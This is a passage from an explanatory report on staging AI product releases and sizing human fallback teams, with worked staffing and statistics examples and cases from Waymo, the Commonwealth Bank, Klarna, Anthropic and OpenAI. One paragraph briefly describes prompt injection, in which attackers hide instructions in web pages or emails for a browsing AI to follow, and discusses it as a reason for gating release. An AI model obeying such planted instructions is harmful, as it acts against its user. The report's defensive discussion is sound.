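Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Robustness may involve backups or fail-safe plans, so the article is relevant to the safe state, but it does not cover the number of staff. Both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They would not normally cover a refund assistant, and the Act largely leaves road vehicles to separate legislation.

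Under that legislation, Regulation 2022/1426, a remote operator may help a fully automated vehicle but may not drive it. According to DGITM (2024), a department of the French transport ministry, the manufacturer must describe what triggers a request and how the person and the vehicle interact. These provisions do not require the manufacturer to demonstrate the fallback's capacity. A proposal for United Nations guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes remote support as a developing area and refers to a forthcoming ISO standard.

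According to Rudin and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration makes commercial drone operators demonstrate that they can fly safely with their proposed number of aircraft per pilot. The tests also cover factors such as distance, weather and route complexity. If the tests produce no failures, the operator may use the proposed number. The agency doesn't choose that number or ask how the operator arrived at it. A robotaxi regulator could adopt the same approach and include a blackout among the test conditions.

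### Seventy-two hours without the AI

A proposal from the AI safety community would require a broader demonstration, in which an institution that depends on AI proves through exercises that it can operate without AI for 72 hours within agreed error limits. The institution would measure how long staff took to regain safe manual control, how many mistakes they made and what share of them had practised. The aim is to distinguish a fallback that staff have rehearsed from one that consists only of formal authority to switch off the AI.

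The proposal's main example is a chemical plant where AI recommends settings and sorts alarms. Independent safety systems can still shut the equipment down if the AI fails, but operators may no longer know how to keep the plant running by hand. There is little direct evidence of this in chemical plants, although the Polish doctors who had worked with AI seemed to have lost some skill at working without it.

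The requirement makes most sense where people ran the service by hand until recently and stopping it would do harm, as in a hospital. It makes less sense for a service that has grown well beyond what its staff could handle by hand. At 1,200 requests an hour and six minutes per request, the refund desk would need 120 people on duty. NATS likewise found that hiring enough people to replace its flight-plan software was unrealistic. Such organisations can still run the exercise with a reduced service. The shop could decide which 80 requests an hour matter most, then test for three days whether eight people at a time could find and settle them.

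### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Critics object that people may write a safety case to satisfy a requirement and learn nothing from it. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A robotaxi company with millions of safe miles could easily make the same assumption about its remote staff.

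Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, so that people could understand and use them, and proposed calling them "risk cases". For a human fallback, the best protection is to tie every claim to a test that the firm could fail. If the desk passes every test the first time, the tests were probably too easy. Someone outside the team should choose the cause of the surge and the date of the drill, and a failure should delay the release. This takes staff time and won't stop a determined firm from choosing a sympathetic outsider, but it makes self-deception harder, especially if the outsider also sees the failed attempts.

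## Widening access in stages and watching for overload

Tests before launch cover only the problems that someone thought of, so firms usually give a new feature to a few users and widen access as results come in. Each time access widens, staff also get more cases. Before each new stage, a firm therefore needs to confirm both that the feature works well enough and that enough staff are on duty to support the users who would be admitted.

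### From unseen running to general release

A cautious release starts in "shadow mode", where the feature runs alongside staff but customers don't see its decisions. At the refund desk, staff would answer every request while the assistant made its own decision. The shop would compare the two and count the requests that the assistant would have escalated. This gives a first estimate of the escalation rate without risk to customers, though someone still has to work out which decision was right when they differ. Shadow mode can't show how customers react to the assistant. It also can't measure handling time properly, because nobody has to take over a conversation that has already gone badly.

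Employees usually come next. They find obvious faults quickly and describe them well. Waymo planned to limit its first rides in four new cities to its employees and admit the public by the end of the year, according to CBT News. But employees know what the product can do, and they are more patient than a customer who is waiting for money.

The firm can then admit a small share of real users, whose requests are less predictable. After a few weeks, it will have much better estimates of the escalation rate and handling time. It can also open the feature to everyone in one city, or for a few hours a day, to look for surges in escalations that a scattered group wouldn't reveal. Users in one place share the same roads, couriers and power cuts, so many of them can need help at once.

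Rare cases appear more often after general release. At 1,200 requests an hour, a situation that comes up once in a million requests appears about every five weeks. If the feature handles only 5% of those requests, the same situation would appear about once every two years.

### Feature switches and canary releases

A *feature switch* is a setting that turns a feature on or off for chosen users without anyone installing new software. The shop can use this switch to give the assistant to one customer in 20, raise the share later, and turn the assistant off within minutes.

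A *canary release* uses such a switch to give a new version to a small random share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. The name comes from the canaries miners carried to warn them of gas. Both groups use the shop on the same days and depend on the same couriers, so a difference between them probably comes from the new version. Suppose the new version escalates 7.5% of requests instead of 5%. If it serves 5% of users and receives 60 requests an hour, escalations rise from three an hour to 4.5, which nobody would notice in a single hour. Over a full day, it produces 108 escalations instead of 72, too large a difference to attribute to chance.

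The small share also limits the harm done before slower checks find a problem. If an update makes a serious mistake in one settled request in 100, and staff check 100 of the new version's settled requests a day, they need about a day to find the first mistake. By then, the assistant would have made about 270 such mistakes if fully released, compared with 14 in a 5% canary.

A canary release can't show whether a surge would overload the desk, though. When the courier's fault triples escalations at a 5% share, the desk gets nine cases an hour instead of three, and its eight people can clear 80. After general release, the same fault produces 180 cases an hour, more than twice what they can clear.

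The desk may also look stronger during a canary than it will later. If people answered every request before the assistant launched, they still handle the other 95% of requests during the canary, which keeps about 114 of them busy. A few extra escalations barely add to their work. The shop faces its first dangerous surge only after it has widened access and moved most of those people elsewhere.

Opening the assistant to every customer in one region, with a desk sized to match, would come closer to a real surge. But the shop would learn about surges only if something broke during the trial, so it would still need the deliberate surge test before launch.

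A feature switch can also increase the load on staff. If the shop turns off the assistant and its software sends every request to staff, 1,200 cases an hour arrive at a desk that can clear 80. The switch should instead return customers to the previous version of the assistant, or show them a message saying they will get an answer later. Someone also has to deal with the refunds the new version left half finished and the cases already waiting, since turning off the feature resolves neither.

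### How many requests eight people can support

The firm can calculate the largest hourly volume that its staff can safely support:

largest safe volume = target utilisation × people on duty ÷ (escalation rate × handling time in hours)

For eight people at 75% utilisation, with 5% of requests escalated and six minutes for each, this gives

0.75 × 8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1) = 1,200 requests an hour

The refund desk is therefore already full. To double its volume to 2,400 requests an hour, the shop has to halve the escalation rate to 2.5% or put about 16 people on duty. Fourteen people would be enough to keep the ten-minute promise on an ordinary day, according to the Erlang C formula. But if escalations tripled for two hours, 14 people would need 22 hours to catch up, compared with ten hours for 16 people.

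Small changes in the inputs add up quickly.

| Situation with eight people rostered | Largest safe volume per hour |
|---|---|
| As planned | 1,200 |
| One person absent | 1,050 |
| Escalation rate of 6% | 1,000 |
| Handling time of 7.5 minutes | 960 |
| All three changes together | 700 |
| Surge with an escalation rate of 15% | 400 |

The shop should use figures from its busiest hour, with separate figures for the people it is about to admit. Suppose it opens the assistant in a second country, where 300 customers an hour write in and the assistant escalates 8% of their requests, perhaps because it knows less about the local law. Total requests grow by a quarter, but escalations rise from 60 an hour to 84. Eight people can clear only 80 an hour, so the backlog grows for as long as demand stays that high.

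At a 15% escalation rate, the cap falls to a third of normal. A firm that can't hire people within an hour must therefore be able to cut the volume that fast, and it can also use the feature switch for this.

### What 3,000 clean cases prove

The gate also needs enough evidence that the assistant rarely makes serious mistakes. The pre-launch test required 3,000 settled requests without one. If the assistant makes them at a rate p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is

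(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a sample of 3,000 cases contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain no failures about 5% of the time. For any sample without failures, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

The assistant settles 1,140 requests an hour, so a rate of one serious mistake in 1,000 requests could mean 27 a day. To show that it makes no more than one a day, staff would have to check about 82,000 requests without finding a serious mistake, which would take 8,200 hours at six minutes each. The shop would do better to limit the harm a mistake can do, for example by requiring a person to approve any refusal of a large refund.

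If staff find one serious mistake in the 3,000 cases, the limit rises to about one in 630. To get back to one in 1,000, they would need to check roughly 4,700 cases in total without finding a second. The shop has to set the sample size and pass mark beforehand, because a team that keeps drawing samples until one has no serious mistakes will eventually approve a bad assistant.

The calculation fails when cases share a cause, because the assistant then tends to get them right or wrong together. Suppose the 3,000 cases are all parcel claims, 30 from each of 100 days, and the courier's data is either right or wrong for the whole day. The shop then has only 100 independent observations. Even if the data was right on all 100 days, it could still be wrong on 3% of days, or about 11 days a year.

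Real cases usually fall between these extremes. If errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9. The 3,000 cases then count as about 770 independent cases, and the limit rises to about one in 260.

A 5% canary receives 3,000 requests in 50 hours, but they all come from the same two days. The gate should therefore require a minimum period as well as a number of cases, and the period should include specified events, such as a holiday weekend or an update to the courier's software.

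After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo cited its experience of more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. Those miles provide only a handful of independent observations of how remote assistance performs in a blackout.

### Who used Claude for Chrome and GPT-6 Astra first

AI developers also release products in stages, though often for reasons other than help desk capacity. In 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its AI model use a web browser on someone's behalf. After its employees had used early versions, Anthropic gave the extension to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, opened a waiting list for others, and said it would widen access as it developed stronger safety measures.

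The main obstacle was *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for the AI to follow. Anthropic later opened the extension to all Max subscribers and said that improvements in resisting such attacks had informed the decision. A stage gate should tie wider access to a safety result in this way.

The staff cap matters less here because the user is usually the fallback. But a pilot with 1,000 people may understate the danger, because people who join a waiting list for an experimental product are probably more careful than later users, and criminals have little reason to write hidden instructions for 1,000 browsers. Attacks by testers are therefore better evidence than a low count of real attacks during the pilot.

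OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra through its stages faster. It gave the model to its own staff weeks before launch. On 3 September 2026 it released the model to a limited set of organisations, which were members of a programme called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow "over the coming days".

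Astra was OpenAI's first model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, and businesses got early access so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A head start of a few days helps those defenders somewhat, but it is short for repairing large systems and gives OpenAI little time to learn from the first group. OpenAI also described the rollout as a timetable. The company may have had private conditions for going further, but a date alone wouldn't stop a release if the first users found something serious.

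### Six alarms for the refund desk

Once a stage opens, the firm has to notice trouble while it can still reverse the release. For each measurement, the table lists an alarm, the action to take, and who can order that action without asking anyone else. The release manager can turn the feature off for everyone, and a deputy has the same authority at night. The table's numbers are invented for the desk of eight.

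| Measurement | Alarm | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate by cause | Seven lost-parcel claims in five minutes, when one is normal | Postpone these claims and tell customers when to expect an answer | Shift lead |
| Slowest answer times: the time within which 95% of answered cases got their answer | Over ten minutes for an hour | Call in staff; admit no new users | Shift lead |
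| Age of the oldest open case | 20 minutes | Find out why it is stuck; accept only the cases the desk can clear | Shift lead |
| Unanswered requests: the share that end without a reply | Twice the usual share for an hour | Contact those customers; reduce the share of users who have the feature | Release manager |
| Missed escalations in a random sample of settled requests | One serious mistake in the day's 100 | Return that type of request to the previous version | Release manager |
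| Human error on cases with known answers | Four mistakes in the day's 40 | Lower the volume; check the screens, breaks and workload | Release manager |

Counting escalations by cause gives the earliest warning of a surge. If the courier's fault adds 120 lost-parcel claims an hour to the usual 12, about 11 arrive every five minutes. An alarm set at seven claims in five minutes would go off within the first five minutes more than nine times in ten, leaving the shift lead a few minutes to act before new customers face a ten-minute wait. Without a surge, it would go off by chance about once every six weeks. An alarm on the total number of escalations would be less sensitive, because harmless changes in other causes would partly hide the rise.

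Answer times can look normal while a desk is failing, because a case has no answer time until someone answers it. If the connection to the staff failed at six o'clock, nobody would answer anything, but the answer times for the previous hour would still look fine. The age of the oldest open case, however, would rise by a minute every minute.

That alarm works better at 20 minutes than at the ten minutes the shop promises. On an ordinary day, about 18 customers wait longer than ten minutes by chance, and staff would soon ignore an alarm that rang so often. Fewer than one customer a day waits longer than 20 minutes by chance.

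Unanswered requests are harder to interpret because the firm has to separate those that no longer needed help from those that people abandoned. It can do this by checking whether a car completed its trip or a customer came back the next day.

The two measures of mistakes take longer to reveal a problem. With 40 test cases a day and a normal human error rate of 2%, an alarm set at four or more mistakes in a day would go off by chance about once in four months. If the error rate rose to 10%, it would go off on 58% of days. That is fast enough to detect problems caused by a confusing new screen or a badly trained group of recruits, but too slow to reliably catch a problem that lasts only one evening.

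Stopping a release should be easier than restarting it. If a shift lead stops the assistant unnecessarily, the shop does without it for an hour. Restarting it without understanding the fault may repeat the damage, so the shop should first require a second person's approval and evidence that the fault is gone.

### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo stopped its freeway service quickly in the spring of 2026 but had more trouble establishing when it could safely restart. The service opened in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, first for riders who had opted in to new features (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). Limiting the riders reduced the number of trips, but the remaining trips could still use roads that the cars handled badly.

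According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until staff had put new precautions in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

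Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, began updating their software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved how cars recognised construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also enabled remote agents to do more if a car entered one. The filing doesn't mention staffing, but this change gives the agents a new and urgent kind of request, which a company should include when it calculates staffing before a restart.

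Waymo extended freeway service to Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but within days three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

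On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing among other reasons a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. Waymo suspended freeway service in its other markets too. It told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, a return to a much earlier stage. Its next recall covered more than 4,400 cars, and on 20 November the company was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

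Waymo may have responded differently in May and the autumn because of how the incidents were spread out. Seven cars in one night led Waymo to restrict freeway driving within a day. Eight entries over five weeks led to a software change, and the broad suspension came only after the regulator acted. This is a guess, since Waymo hasn't explained the decision, but an alarm designed to catch clusters can easily miss incidents that are spread out. Counting incidents by cause over a month as well as over an hour would help catch them.

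The department's order is itself a stage gate, because Waymo may return only after it demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. This must include evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Deciding how much evidence is enough is hard. Thousands of uneventful freeway trips are weak evidence if few of them passed a closed lane, so Waymo should count how many separate closures, of different layouts, its cars handled correctly.

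A firm can sometimes restrict a feature instead of withdrawing it entirely. According to NHTSA, Waymo found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, and by 20 April it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. This kept the cars in service on dry days. But the changes weren't enough everywhere, and in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas after cars had entered flooded streets.

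### A falling crash rate and a growing workload

Waymo kept growing through these problems. On 14 August, California's utilities commission issued its decision on the safety plan for a wider service area in the state (CPUC, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo expanded across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego that month. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, citing the New York Times, reports that the fleet has quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas.

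Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, although the crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A rider deciding whether to get in should look at the crash rate, but Waymo's Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, needs enough staff to handle the total number of accidents.

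The same applies to ordinary requests. In February, Waymo's 70 agents on duty had at most 106 seconds per ride. The same number of agents would have at most 85 seconds at the half-million weekly trips Waymo reported in November. They would have at most 42 seconds at the million weekly trips that CBT News gives as Waymo's target for the end of the year. Waymo has probably added agents since February or reduced the number of requests per ride, but it would need to do a lot of one or the other.

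Some of the surges that come with growth fall on known dates. On 4 July more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions as the crowd tried to leave. Some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours. A federal regulator wrote that month that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme" cases. Fireworks on Independence Day aren't either, and a company can close part of its service area for the evening without waiting for an alarm.

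### Removing the people

Cutting the staff behind a feature should have its own stage gate, because it is much harder to reverse than a software release. According to ITPro, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union disputed that calls were falling and took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank then conceded that workloads had increased. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that managers had been scheduling overtime. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said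 its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to the Cootamundra Herald.

Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week had been right, a rough calculation should have raised doubts about cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week supply 1,710 hours. To fill that time, 2,000 calls would each have to last 51 minutes, or about half an hour if staff spent only 60% of their paid time on calls. The bank may have expected further reductions or had other reasons that it didn't publish, but the figure it gave seems to justify cutting far fewer jobs.

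It isn't clear that the bot caused the extra calls, since call volumes rise for many reasons. The bank could have applied a gate without knowing the cause, by checking only whether the remaining staff could handle the calls that were arriving. The bank was also lucky that it could still offer the affected staff the choice of staying or taking voluntary redundancy. A few months later, it might have had to recruit and train new staff.

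Klarna still had several thousand customer service agents after its push into AI, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*, so the common account that it replaced its staff with AI and then hired them back is too simple. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). He promised customers that a human would always be available. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes the existing agents as outsourced. The company was trying out a new group of freelance agents, including students and entrepreneurs, partly to replace them.

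In 2025 Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month, according to CX Dive. Klarna also reported that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "still AI-first" and would not replace employees who left, apart from hiring the freelancers. So the reversal mostly concerned who should answer the remaining third of inquiries and how well. The company's favourable figures contrast with its chief executive's complaint about quality, perhaps because speed and repeat contacts don't capture everything that customers value. Before removing staff, a company should therefore check customers' ratings of the cases that staff handle, as well as savings and speed.

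Staffing decisions should also account for surges. Suppose the refund assistant improves, and escalations fall from 60 an hour to 48. Seven people could now keep the ten-minute promise comfortably, so the shop considers cutting one of the eight jobs. If the courier's fault added 120 cases an hour for two hours, seven people would then take about nine hours to catch up, and eight would take five and a half. The shop can reasonably accept the slower recovery to save a salary.

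The safest way to try a smaller team is to give the eighth person other work for a few months, including a busy season, while keeping their training and access up to date. If no alarms go off, the shop can make the change permanent, but it should first find out how long it would take to hire and train a replacement. If that takes two months, reversing the cut will take at least that long, even though the shop can turn off the assistant in a minute.
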